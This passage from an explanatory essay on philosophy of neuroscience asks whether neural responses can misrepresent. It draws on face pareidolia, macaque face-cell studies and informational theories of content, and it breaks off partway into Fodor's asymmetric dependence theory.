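# Can neural responses misrepresent? Function, task relevance and the content of neural representations

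## What would it mean for a neural response to misrepresent?

Neuroscientists commonly describe the brain as representing the world. Activity in one region stands for an animal's location, and activity in another for the direction in which something is moving. If brain activity stands for things in anything like the way a map does, it should sometimes be wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge where there is none. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what would make an inner state wrong, and neuroscientists have more recently joined them because the question arises in their own data.

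The fusiform face area (FFA), a region of the human visual cortex that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, is a convenient example. People sometimes see faces in objects such as electrical outlets, with two slots for eyes and a hole for a mouth. Psychologists call this face pareidolia, and it shows up in FFA activity. *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) used 32 photographs of face-like objects, 32 of matching objects that don't look like faces, and 32 of human faces. Observers rated, from 0 to 10, how easily they could see a face in each photograph. The average was 9.96 for the human faces, 6.27 for the face-like objects and 0.70 for the matching objects. The researchers also scanned a separate group of volunteers and trained a classifier on the patterns of activity in several brain regions. The classifier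 could tell the face-like objects from the matching ones using activity from the FFA or one other face-selective region, but not using activity from regions selective for objects or scenes.

What should one make of the FFA's response to the outlet? Three verdicts are open:

- The response is an error. It signals a face, and no face is there.
- The response is correct. It signals something broader than "face", such as "face or face-like object", and the outlet is one of those.
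- The response signals nothing. The outlet causes it, as sunlight causes a leaf to turn green, and there is nothing for it to be right or wrong about.

Wardle and colleagues describe pareidolia as a natural error of the face-detection system, which is the language of the first verdict. But the choice of language needs a defence. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, imagine for the sake of argument that outlets and faces produce indistinguishable activity in the FFA. Someone who asks only what that activity carries information about, they point out, can treat it as a perfectly good representation of "face or outlet". (The real responses do differ: Wardle and colleagues' classifier could also tell face-like objects from human faces.)

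It matters whether a neural response misrepresents, because a false internal state can explain an animal's mistake. If a frog snaps at a pebble, a state in its brain with the content "prey" would explain why it did what would have made sense if prey had been there. If that state was correct, or had no content, something else has to explain the mistake.

### Vehicle, content and target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Something in the person's head, presumably a neural state, represents the newspaper as a cat. Philosophers call this physical state the vehicle. Its content is *cat*. The person applies it to the newspaper, which is the target, a term introduced by the philosopher Robert Cummins. The person misrepresents the newspaper because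 the content picks out cats and the newspaper is not a cat.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) uses "content" to mean the objects, properties and conditions that a representation is about. His example is a thought about dinner with the content that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. Content of this kind has a correctness condition, which is what must hold for the representation to be correct. The pasta thought is correct if each person does need 150 grams, and false if the guests need more.

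The newspaper or the neural state is false only when its content doesn't match its target. This is why the FFA case is hard. The scanner measures the vehicle, or at least the blood flow that goes with it, and the experimenter chose the target and put it on the screen. But nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring content, and the verdicts differ over what the content is.

What the response is about is also open to question. It seems obvious that the FFA's response, if it is about anything, is about the outlet, but one could also take it to be about the pattern of light on the retina, which does have the layout of a face. According to Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, it is widely agreed that any theory of representation must allow contents to concern distant things, such as the colour of an approaching cab, as well as the nearer stages of the causal chain. A theory that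 allowed only the nearer stages would leave perception little to be wrong about, and so would make perceptual error very rare.

Martínez notes that researchers can also call a state a "vehicle" without taking a stand on which content it carries, or whether it carries any. "Neural response" is similarly neutral. It means measured activity that changes with a stimulus, which leaves open the possibility that the response signals nothing.

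### Natural signs

Smoke is a natural sign of fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this term for a state of the world that carries information about another because the two go together. Spots on the face are a natural sign of measles, and expanding metal is a natural sign of rising temperature. Feser (2010), explaining Dretske's view, says that such a sign cannot misrepresent because what it means in this natural sense is whatever caused it. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ringing is a sign of the fault, and only the householder who goes to open the door has made a mistake.

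The number of rings in a tree is normally a good guide to its age, but Martínez observes that a tree that has survived severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years. A forester who counts them will then get the age wrong. Nothing inside the tree reads the rings, however, so nothing inside it is misled, and the rings are "wrong" only by the forester's standard.

Heart rate rises with excitement, and FFA activity rises when a face comes into view. Both are natural signs, as smoke is a sign of fire. If FFA activity represents faces in a richer sense, it must differ from smoke in some way, and most philosophers look for that difference in the possibility of error.

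### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the common view as a slogan, "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing". On this view, a mental state with the content *cat* applies to all cats and nothing else, so using it to label a dog must count as a mistake. If no use of the state could count as a mistake, it would fit whatever set it off, and calling its content *cat* would add nothing to a list of the things that set it off. We evaluate beliefs as true or false, memories as accurate or inaccurate, and perceptions as veridical or illusory, but we could not draw such distinctions for a state that fits everything it is applied to.

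Second, representations can be about things that do not exist. People can love Santa Claus and search for unicorns, so a representation need not stand in any physical relation to the thing it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple detector that normally enters a certain state in response to red. If that state has the content "there is red" and the detector can enter it when nothing red is present, then even this device can represent an instance of red that does not exist. This capacity for error is the first step towards representing things like unicorns, though still far from it.

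The requirement is only that a state could be wrong, so a state that happens never to be wrong can still meet it. Philosophers also allow exceptions. A representation with the content "something or nothing" would be correct whatever happened. In dreaming, and perhaps in desiring, misrepresentation may not be possible, although the states involved seem to have content. Martínez discusses the related case of commands, which are representations whose purpose is to get the receiver to do something. Commands do not describe the world, so they cannot misdescribe it, but there can be commands that the receiver ought not to obey.

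Not every researcher who uses the word "representation" requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. Baker and colleagues report that researchers, especially in machine learning, often count any internal state that carries information about something as a representation of it. This usage is convenient for many purposes, and it makes heart rate a representation of excitement. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan says that the robust notion of representation the philosopher Jerry Fodor had in mind leaves room for misrepresentation, while "merely representing" does not. So a neuroscientist who means only that the FFA carries information about faces has not yet claimed anything that would make its response to the outlet an error. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting from carrying information to representing in the robust sense the disjunction problem, and theories of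 content exist in large part to solve it.

### Mistaken beliefs, broken mechanisms and noise

Several other things can go wrong in or around a brain, and it is easy to take them for misrepresentation by a neural response.

A neural response that misrepresents is different from a mistaken belief. People who see a face in an outlet seldom believe that it has one, and the observers who gave the face-like objects a rating of 6.27 presumably knew what they were looking at. Beliefs belong to the whole person, whereas any content in the FFA would be what Shea calls "subpersonal", meaning that it lacks the complications of belief and consciousness. A state of the visual system can be false while the person knows better, and a person can believe on a friend's word that someone is standing at a dark window while their visual system registers nobody.

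Misrepresenting is also different from malfunctioning. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland may be unable to do so, but it does not thereby misrepresent anything. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is broken, but it is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees. A system can also misrepresent without being broken. A healthy visual system can go wrong if the object in front of it is misleading enough. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the brain has a face detector whose broad tuning makes it miss few faces but also raise some false alarms. If so, the outlet would fool a detector that is working properly.

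Random noise is the hardest to separate from misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues consider a frog catching prey. A stroke or noise inside the nervous system might disrupt the frog's strike, but the content of the disturbed activity would not explain the disruption. By contrast, stimulating the right neurons might make the frog hallucinate a worm, and the content "worm" would help to explain why it struck. Shea relies on a similar distinction in a reply to critics. Patients with delusions suffer partly because they radically misrepresent the world, so the content of their states explains the failure. In cases of lesions or priming, the behaviour is explained by the physical properties of the vehicles.

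Noise and misrepresentation are harder to separate than in these examples, because "noise" refers to a state's cause and "false" refers to whether its content matches the world. If random firing put the frog's brain into the state that normally goes with a worm, the result could be a false representation caused by noise. Scientists also use "noise" for any variation they have not accounted for, and Baker and colleagues warn that some of this variation may reflect real features of the environment that nobody measured.

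Noise is a poor explanation, at least for the outlet. Wardle and colleagues tested their classifier on objects that were not in its training data, and it still distinguished face-like objects from ordinary ones. This requires the FFA to respond to face-like objects fairly consistently. Damage is also a poor explanation, because the effect held across a group of volunteers, and monkeys also behave as if they see faces in such objects.

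### Selectivity

A neuron or a region is selective for a category when it responds more strongly to that category than to others. Taubert, Robinson and Mattingley note that researchers often classify groups of neurons in the visual cortex by the stimuli that excite them most. Neurons classified this way can still respond considerably to other stimuli.

The evidence that made the FFA famous was of this kind. Kanwisher and colleagues reported in 1997 that its activity was higher when people saw a face than when they saw another object, such as a house. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues that this result established that the FFA carries information about faces, but not how much. The region responded to faces from the front and from the side but not to houses, so its response seems to be specific to faces and independent of viewing angle. But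 specificity is always relative to the alternatives tested, and a house is easy to tell from a face. An electrical outlet would be a much harder test, because its two slots and hole look like eyes and a mouth.

Selectivity also comes in degrees. A hypothetical neuron might fire 40 times a second for a face, 25 times for a face-like outlet and 5 times for a plain one. It would be selective for faces by any ordinary standard, but whether its response to the face-like outlet is an error depends on what its activity represents. If activity above some threshold means "face", the response is an error only if 25 spikes a second is above that threshold. If the activity represents how face-like an object is, an intermediate rate is correct. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes an ongoing debate over how far the FFA is selective for things other than faces, and a corresponding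 one over whether it represents faces or a broader category.

The two debates correspond, but answering one does not automatically answer the other. A highly selective response could have a broad content if the other things that fit the content are rare, and a response with a narrow content could be quite unselective. Baker and colleagues point out that fleeing from something harmless does an animal much less harm than failing to flee from a predator. An alarm state with the content "a predator is nearby" might therefore be useful even if most of the things that set it off were shadows.

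## What do face-selective neurons respond to besides faces?

Kanwisher and colleagues identified the FFA using scans that measured blood flow, and even a small piece of the region contains a great many neurons. A moderate response to an outlet could therefore come from a few neurons responding strongly or from many responding weakly. Distinguishing these possibilities requires recording from individual neurons, and most of the detailed recordings come from macaque monkeys.

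In the 1970s, Charlie Gross was among the first to find neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. He found them in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a large region involved in recognising objects. These "face cells" cluster in "face patches" a few millimetres wide, and in 2006 Tsao and colleagues described one patch in a paper titled *A cortical region consisting entirely of face-selective cells*. The patches discussed here are, from the back of IT to the front, the posterior lateral (PL), middle lateral (ML) and anterior medial (AM).

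Studies of these neurons often use two measures of a cell's preference for faces. The face selectivity index is (F − O)/(F + O), where F is the cell's average response to faces and O is its average response to other objects, usually after subtracting its background firing. An index of 0 means no preference, and an index of 1/3 means the cell responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects. The other measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the responses.

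By either measure, the preference is real and often large. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* (2018) reports an index above 0.33 for 90% of the cells tested in ML. The preference also holds for ordinary scenes, not just cut-out pictures. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) used 700 photographs of ordinary scenes and compared responses to those with prominent faces and those without faces or animals. The average d′ ranged from 1.46 to 3.71 in four monkeys with electrodes in face patches, and was 0.15 in a fifth with electrodes in the primary visual cortex. But ML may not consist entirely of face-selective cells. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded with denser probes and found that only 54.5% of 310 cells in ML reached even a d′ of 0.2. They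 attribute this to the probes, which pick up weakly responsive neurons and often extended beyond the patch.

### Where a face ought to be

Face cells respond weakly to bodies, at least when a body appears on its own at the centre of view. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, tested face cells under conditions closer to ordinary vision. They implanted electrode arrays in ML in two macaques, and in PL in one of them, with 28 to 32 responsive recording sites in each array. Each monkey kept its gaze on a dot while large photographs of scenes appeared in many positions. Over the course of the experiment, every part of a photograph fell within the cells' receptive field, the area of the visual field in which a stimulus drives them, so the researchers could map which parts the cells responded to.

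With isolated pictures, the sites in ML responded selectively to faces. Their index for faces against other objects averaged 0.63 in one monkey and 0.64 in the other, which means they responded more than four times as strongly to faces. But when an object in a scene hid a person's face, the sites still responded more strongly to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the picture. They did the same when a mask, a basket or a paper bag covered the face. The response to a hidden face took longer to differ from the response to the rest of the picture, at 119 and 139 milliseconds in the two monkeys, compared with 92 and 97 milliseconds for the same faces uncovered.

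The researchers also pasted the same object into a picture twice, once on top of a body and once somewhere else. The cells in ML responded more to the copy on the body. In another test, non-face objects activated the cells only when there was a body underneath. Adding a body did not increase the response to a real face, perhaps because that response was already near its maximum.

Face cells' responses to bodies don't seem to come from a second sensitive zone just below the first. When Arcaro and colleagues showed headless bodies at eight orientations, the response tended to peak when the missing head would have fallen on the receptive field, wherever that put the body. But the cells also responded when the feet fell there, especially if the body was upside down. Some of the photographs still showed a sliver of head or neck, which might have caused the response, but similar features elsewhere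 in the same pictures had little effect. The experiments used two animals and between 7 and 15 pictures per comparison, which is enough to show that the effect exists but too few to explain why the response varied from picture to picture.

Arcaro and colleagues think the cells acquire this sensitivity through a lifetime of seeing faces on top of bodies. To test whether learning could produce it, they examined AlexNet, an artificial network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, none of which was "face" or "body". Faces and bodies produced similar patterns of activity in the late layers of the trained network, but not in untrained copies. So learning of this kind is possible, though a network is weak evidence that monkeys learn the same way. The effect may extend to people. Earlier scanning work, which Arcaro and colleagues review, found that the human FFA responds more to a blurred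 face when there is a body below it, but that a body makes no difference to its response to a clear face.

These results complicate the choice between the contents "face" and "face or face-like object". A hat on a pair of shoulders doesn't look like a face, so neither content covers it. A man with a paper bag over his head does have a face, though, and it is exactly where the cells respond.

### Images evolved to drive face cells

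In most experiments, researchers can test a neuron only on pictures they think of. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, instead used a method called XDream, which shows a monkey synthetic pictures from an image-generating network, measures how strongly a neuron responds to each, and uses the responses to generate the next set. Over many rounds, the pictures evolve towards whatever drives that neuron. The main analysis covered 39 images evolved from face cells (index above 0.5) and 47 evolved from neurons that preferred non-faces.

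The images evolved from face cells' responses drove those cells about as well as photographs of faces did, and sometimes better. One cell in ML fired 26 spikes a second above its background rate for human faces, 18 above it for monkey faces and 64 above it for the images evolved from its own responses. For non-face objects, its firing fell 4 spikes a second below the background rate.

Bardon and colleagues then asked people what they saw. For photographs of chairs, 86% of the one-word answers were "chair". For the images from face cells, the most common answer was "monkey" (14%), and only 4% of answers were "face". For the images from other neurons, 3% of answers were "monkey" and 2% were "face". The search did not usually end at a recognisable face, although the image generator can make one. The generator can't produce realistic photographs, but when the researchers had it imitate photographs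 of real faces as a control, people most often called the results "face" (30%), "man" (20%) or "woman" (13%).

The evolved images were still slightly face-like. When people had to choose among five category labels, they picked "face" more often for images from face cells than for images from other neurons. Face cells also tended to respond more strongly to ordinary photographs that people rated as more face-like, including photographs of non-faces. But the evolved images evoked some of the highest firing rates in the study despite fairly low ratings.

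Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells are tuned to visual features that correlate with faces, rather than to faces as a category. However, they compared monkeys' cells with human ratings, and a macaque might see a face in an image that a person calls "art". The raters' most common answer was "monkey", which adds to this concern.

The responses of cells further back in IT depend even less on a whole face. Bardon and colleagues excluded PL from their group of face cells because cells there are known to respond to single eyes. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* (2018) used 82 pictures in which face parts, especially the eye, appeared in various positions inside a face outline. In posterior IT, 21 of these arrangements each produced more than 90% of the response to a correctly arranged face, including some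 that could not have been a face seen from the front.

### Ordinary objects and objects with a face in them

Face cells also respond weakly to ordinary objects. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, recorded from cells in and around macaque face patches while showing the monkeys hundreds of objects. Some non-face objects drove a cell more than others, and a cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The pattern also gave information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain the link between object responses and face preference, so it must depend on more complex features that faces share with other things.

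Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to face-like objects in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*. They recorded from 208 sites in central IT and 163 in anterior IT across eight macaques. Each site picks up spikes from several neighbouring neurons. The pictures included 100 face-like objects and 100 matching objects of the same kinds without a visible face. The more a site preferred faces to other objects, the more it preferred face-like objects to their matches, with a correlation of 0.7 in central IT and 0.61 in anterior IT.

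The preference for face-like objects was much weaker than the one for faces. Sharma and colleagues counted a site as face-selective if its d′ for faces was above 1. At those sites, the average d′ for face-like objects against matching objects that were not face-like was 0.3 in central IT and 0.53 in anterior IT, so the responses to the two kinds of object overlapped heavily.

If face cells tracked how face-like an object looks, they should respond most to the objects in which people most easily see a face. But people's ratings of how face-like a new set of 200 face-like objects looked explained only about 0% of the variation in a single face-selective site's responses in central IT and about 2% in anterior IT. Combining all the sites raised this to only 2.5% and 6.7%. Bardon and colleagues found that responses rose with ratings, but their photographs ranged from real faces to wheels and clouds.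 A relation that holds over such a wide range can easily disappear among objects that mostly look somewhat like faces.

To find out what makes the cells respond, Sharma and colleagues cut the pictures into quarters. In one version they shuffled the quarters, which keeps the parts but breaks up the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. In another they showed single quarters and added up the responses to those containing the "eyes". They also asked people how easily they could see a face in the altered pictures. The table gives the d′ between face-like and matching objects after each change, as a percentage of its value for the intact pictures.

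| | Face cells, central IT | Face cells, anterior IT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15.4% |
| "Eye" quarters alone | 75% | 78% | 15.5% |

When pictures of face-like objects are shuffled, people almost stop seeing a face. Even the small remaining effect may overstate what they saw, because the people who still rated the shuffled pictures as more face-like tended to be those who admitted to mentally reassembling the pieces. In the cells, most of the preference for face-like objects survives shuffling, even though the parts seen alone are just holes in a belt or the yolk of an egg. The arrangement does seem to matter in central IT, where shuffling reduced the preference more at face-selective sites than at others. But Sharma and colleagues fitted a model only to responses to objects with no real or apparent face, and it predicted how strongly each site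 would prefer face-like objects, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76. The cells can therefore produce most of this preference without any special sensitivity to things that look like faces.

This is another comparison across species, between macaque neurons and human ratings. Taubert, Wardle and Ungerleider (2020, *What does a “face cell” want?*) scanned macaques and found that some of their face patches respond to face-like objects. Monkeys also look longer at such objects than at matched objects that don't look like faces. But *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) describes the evidence that other animals experience pareidolia, or see faces in objects, as mixed, and says that more recent evidence suggests it is peculiar to humans. If macaques don't see faces in these objects, a mismatch between their neurons and human ratings is less surprising,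 and human neurons might not show the same mismatch.

### How the response in the human brain changes

In people, the scans by Wardle and colleagues show that face-selective regions also respond to face-like objects, but this response is much less distinctive than the response to faces. Their classifier used FFA activity to separate human faces from ordinary objects with an effect size of 1.87 (the average accuracy above chance, divided by its standard deviation across volunteers). When it separated face-like objects from matching ones, the effect size was 0.64, and the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy was 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The claim that only face-selective regions make this second distinction is also less secure than it sounds, because activity in the object-selective region gave an effect of 0.34 in the same direction, which fell short of significance with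 16 volunteers.

fMRI is too slow to track changes in brain activity within a second, so Wardle and colleagues showed the same photographs to 22 people while using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, millisecond by millisecond. A classifier was best at telling face-like objects from matching objects that did not look like faces about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Its accuracy at telling human faces from objects first peaked at the same time, so the response to face-like objects does not come from a slow, deliberate reinterpretation of the picture.

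Human faces produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, but face-like objects did not. At 160 milliseconds, the pattern of activity for face-like objects was closer to the pattern for human faces than the pattern for matching objects was. A hundred milliseconds later, the face-like objects were grouped with the matching objects instead. The classifier could still tell face-like and matching objects apart at most later moments, though far less well.

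The early stage probably involves the FFA. When Wardle and colleagues compared the two kinds of recording, leaving out the human faces, the pattern in the FFA matched the magnetic signal only at 160 and 175 milliseconds. They describe the change as the brain quickly correcting its error. That is slightly at odds with what people report, because they can still see the face in an outlet after a quarter of a second.

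### A code that switches

Most of the macaque studies described so far averaged each cell's response over 100 milliseconds or more. Shi and colleagues found that such averages can hide a change in what the cell responds to. They recorded from ML and AM in three macaques while showing them at least 1,050 photographs of human faces and 1,392 of other objects, for 150 milliseconds each.

Shi and colleagues ran every picture through AlexNet and reduced the result to 60 numbers, **f**, which describe the picture's visual features. They modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum of these features, r = **c** · **f**. The weights **c** form the cell's "preferred axis", the direction in feature space that runs from pictures that drive the cell weakly to pictures that drive it strongly. They estimated this axis twice for each cell, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to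 faces. If a cell has a single fixed tuning, as Vinken and colleagues' results suggest, the two axes should point the same way.

Over the whole response, the arrows from objects and the arrows from faces did not agree. Those from objects consistently pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie, which fits the finding that an object drives a face cell more if it shares features with faces. Those from faces pointed in many different directions. But when Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows, the two arrows agreed at first, between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The arrow from faces then changed direction in less than 20 milliseconds, while the arrow from objects stayed where it was. In the two main dimensions of the space, 62% of the cells in ML and 57% of those in AM clearly reversed their preference for faces, and the cells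 became sensitive to new features that differ from one face to another.

This revises the earlier finding but doesn't overturn it. Face cells begin with a general code, which would be useful for detecting a face, and they keep using it for objects. When the picture is a face, they switch to a face-specific code that better distinguishes one face from another. With enough cells, Shi and colleagues could reconstruct individual faces more accurately from the later activity than from the earlier activity. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, said in The Transmitter's article *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning that assume a cell has one fixed response to a stimulus.

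The switch also provides a second measure, besides firing strength, of how a face patch treats a picture. Some pictures of animal bodies without visible faces drove the cells harder than some faces did, much as in Arcaro and colleagues' experiments, but did not trigger the switch. Some degraded faces triggered it even though they drove the cells weakly. To score single pictures, Shi and colleagues checked whether the cells that responded most at 60 to 80 milliseconds were among the least responsive at 100 to 120. Human and monkey faces produced a clear reversal. Results for dog faces varied, and face-like objects, taken from Wardle and colleagues' collection, produced a weaker reversal. So in macaques, as in people, the response to a face-like object starts out much like the response to a face and then seems to diverge from it, although the macaque study recorded single neurons and the human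 study measured the whole brain.

### From tuning to content

Bardon and colleagues use the term "word model" for the idea that an everyday word such as "face" captures what a cell is tuned to. The recordings mostly contradict this idea. A face cell's response comes in degrees, it depends on features that many objects have, such as dark round spots, and it can depend on a nearby body. For faces, the tuning also changes within a fraction of a second. The effect of the body is a problem for simple feature accounts too, because the same hat activates a cell in one position relative to the body and not in another.

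Bardon and colleagues go beyond describing what face cells respond to and claim that the cells represent visual features, not a semantic category. But any cell that detects faces must rely on visual features, whatever its response represents, because only light reaches the eye. They also hold that a cell selective for a semantic category should respond only to that category. A cell that met this condition could never signal a face where there was none, so requiring it of every cell that represents faces would rule out that kind of mistake from the start.

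## Why does information alone leave no room for error?

On the simplest theory of content, a neural response represents whatever it carries information about. This theory also rules out mistakes from the start, and not just for face cells. Researchers rely on something like it when they record from a neuron, find what makes it respond, and conclude that this is what the neuron represents.

The theory needs an account of what it is to carry information. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) describes a signal's informational content as a condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1981) puts this in terms of probability. As Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state R carries the information that S is the case if the probability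 of S is 1 given R, but below 1 given the background conditions alone. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, in the circumstances, there is never smoke without fire.

### The disjunction problem

Applied to faces and outlets, this definition leads to the disjunction problem in five steps:

1. Suppose that a response R occurs to faces and to face-like objects, and to nothing else.
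2. If R represents faces, then it is an error when R occurs to an outlet.
3. R carries the information that a face is present only if there is a face every time R occurs. Because of the outlet, there isn't, so R does not carry that information.
4. Every time R occurs, there is either a face or a face-like object. R does carry the information that one or the other is present.
5. If R represents what it carries information about, it represents "face or face-like object". The outlet is a face-like object, so R is correct.

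The same reasoning would rule out any other error, because anything that sets off the response can be added to its content with another "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists things that might set off a brain state that supposedly means "dog", including a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD, a microelectrode, a brain tumour and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The theory needs a reason to exclude these other causes, or the state will mean "dog, fox, LSD or question". Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984.

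Step 3 depends on Dretske's very strict definition, and Artiga and Sebastián note that in nature one state hardly ever makes another certain. A looser definition makes error possible. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out that misrepresentation is obviously possible under the theory that a belief has the content p when the belief and p are positively correlated.

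But a looser theory also has to choose between contents. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 things, of which 100 are faces, 20 are face-like objects and 880 are neither. A neural response occurs to every face and face-like object, and to nothing else. The response raises the probability that the person is looking at a face from 10% to 83%. If its content is "face", 20 of the 120 responses are errors. But the response also raises the probability of "face or face-like object" from 12% to 100%, and if that is its content, none of the responses is an error. The response is positively correlated with both, so positive correlation isn't enough to determine which is the content.

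A neural response also correlates with many other things. In Artiga and Sebastián's example, activity in the eye's light-sensitive cells makes it more likely that the sun is up, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. Sober and colleagues look for circumstances in which natural selection would favour a belief with the content "X" over one with the content "X or Y", but this relies on natural selection as well as correlation. A theory that uses only information could instead say that the content is whatever the response carries the most information about.

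### How much information does a response carry?

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Stephan Pohl and colleagues set out a group of measures that can make this comparison. The measures start from entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable. If a variable x can take several values, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

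where the sum runs over all the values. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that always comes up heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If s is a feature of the world, such as whether a face is present, and r is the neural response, then

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r),

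where H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains once r is known. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the response reveals as much about the feature as the feature does about the response.

Pohl and colleagues use these quantities to define three properties that neuroscientists look for in a representation:

- **Sensitivity**, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. If it is 1, one can infer the feature from the response without error.
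- **Specificity**, I(s;r)/H(r), is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. If it is 1, the feature settles what the response will be.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), measures whether some other feature n makes a difference to the response once s is fixed. If it is 1, the other feature makes no further difference.

They add a fourth property, functionality, which concerns whether the brain uses the response. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" have different meanings in medicine, where they are the proportions of positive and negative cases, respectively, that a test gets right. By these definitions, the response in the example, used as a test for faces, would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 98%, since it would get 880 of the 900 looks at things that are not faces right.

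### A thousand looks

In the example, a face is present in a tenth of the looks, so the uncertainty about whether a face is present is H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If the response does not occur, there is certainly no face. If it does occur, the probability that a face is present is five in six, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The response occurs in 12% of looks, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.12 × 0.65, or about 0.08 bits. The response therefore removes about 0.39 bits on average. It leaves no uncertainty about whether a "face or face-like object" is present.

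| | "Face" | "Face or face-like object" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the feature | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Mutual information with the response | 0.39 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.74 | 1 |

The broader content does better on every measure, including invariance. If s is "face", whether the thing is a face-like object explains all the remaining variation in the response, so invariance to that feature is 0. If s is "face or face-like object", no variation remains to explain, and Pohl and colleagues assign an invariance of 1 to a similar case.

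The broader content scores higher because it more closely matches the occasions on which the response occurs, not because it is broad. A still broader content, "anything at all", would be true on every occasion, so the response would carry no information about it. Every response to something outside the content, and every failure to respond to something inside it, lowers the score, so a content with neither kind of error gets a perfect score. If content is whatever gets the highest score, and any combination of things can be a candidate, then a response with consistent triggers can never be wrong.

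The scores also depend on which pictures the experimenter shows. Wardle and colleagues used equal numbers of faces, face-like objects and ordinary objects in their brain scans. With that mixture, the sensitivity and specificity of the imagined response to "face" would both fall to 0.27, even though the response itself would not change. If the experimenter left out the face-like objects, both would rise to 1. "Face" would then tie with the broader content, because no picture in the experiment would distinguish them, but no mixture of these pictures would put "face" ahead.

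Pohl and colleagues discuss a similar risk with a response that supposedly represents how ripe an apple is. If the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Testing apples that are green when ripe would expose the mistake. This is good experimental practice, but testing outlets in the same way only favours "face or face-like object" as the content of the response.

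This does not count against the measures as descriptions of data. Pohl and colleagues say that their framework does not aim to settle what a representation is, and they expect real representations to be inaccurate. For example, people who are bad at telling trees apart might represent a tree as a beech when it is not, even if tree species is the feature that their representation is most sensitive to. But this example assumes that the representation means "beech" and not "beech or something easily mistaken for one". Pohl and colleagues do compare a combined feature with its parts in another imagined case, where a response occurs when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature alone carries any information about the response, and they conclude that it represents the combination. That is plausible in their case, but with faces, the same preference for the best match would make every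 consistent error part of the content.

### Dretske's learning period

One way to keep face-like objects out of the content is to ignore some of the occasions when the response occurs. In 1977, Dennis Stampe proposed that only causes that operate in normal conditions should count. That might exclude LSD and foxes seen in fog, but people see faces in electrical outlets even in good light, at close range and with a healthy brain.

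Dretske proposed in 1981 that the information a brain state carries during learning fixes its content, whatever happens afterwards. While a child is learning what dogs are, a teacher makes sure that the relevant state comes to occur only when there is a dog, so by the end of this period its content is "dog". If a fox later sets off the state, its content is still "dog", so the state is false.

Fodor's main objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that if the child had seen a fox on the last day of training, it would have set off the state just as a fox did later. So the child may equally well have learned to respond to "dog or fox", which went unnoticed because the training included no foxes. One could reply that the teacher meant the child to learn "dog", but then the content of the child's state depends on the content of the teacher's intention, and the theory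 was supposed to explain content without assuming any.

Fodor also objected that learning has no clear end. This is a serious problem for face cells, which have no teacher to mark one. If, as Arcaro and colleagues suggest, the cells acquire their sensitivity over a lifetime of seeing faces on bodies, there may be no early period without face-like objects, and any cut-off for learning would be arbitrary. Dretske later adopted a different kind of theory, which explains content through the functions that states acquire.

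### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he developed in 1987 and 1990, keeps all the causes but ranks them. The idea is that foxes set off the "dog" state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs didn't set it off, foxes wouldn't either. But if people became better at recognising foxes, so that foxes no longer set it off, dogs still would. Applied to faces, the theory says that R means "face" if it meets three conditions:

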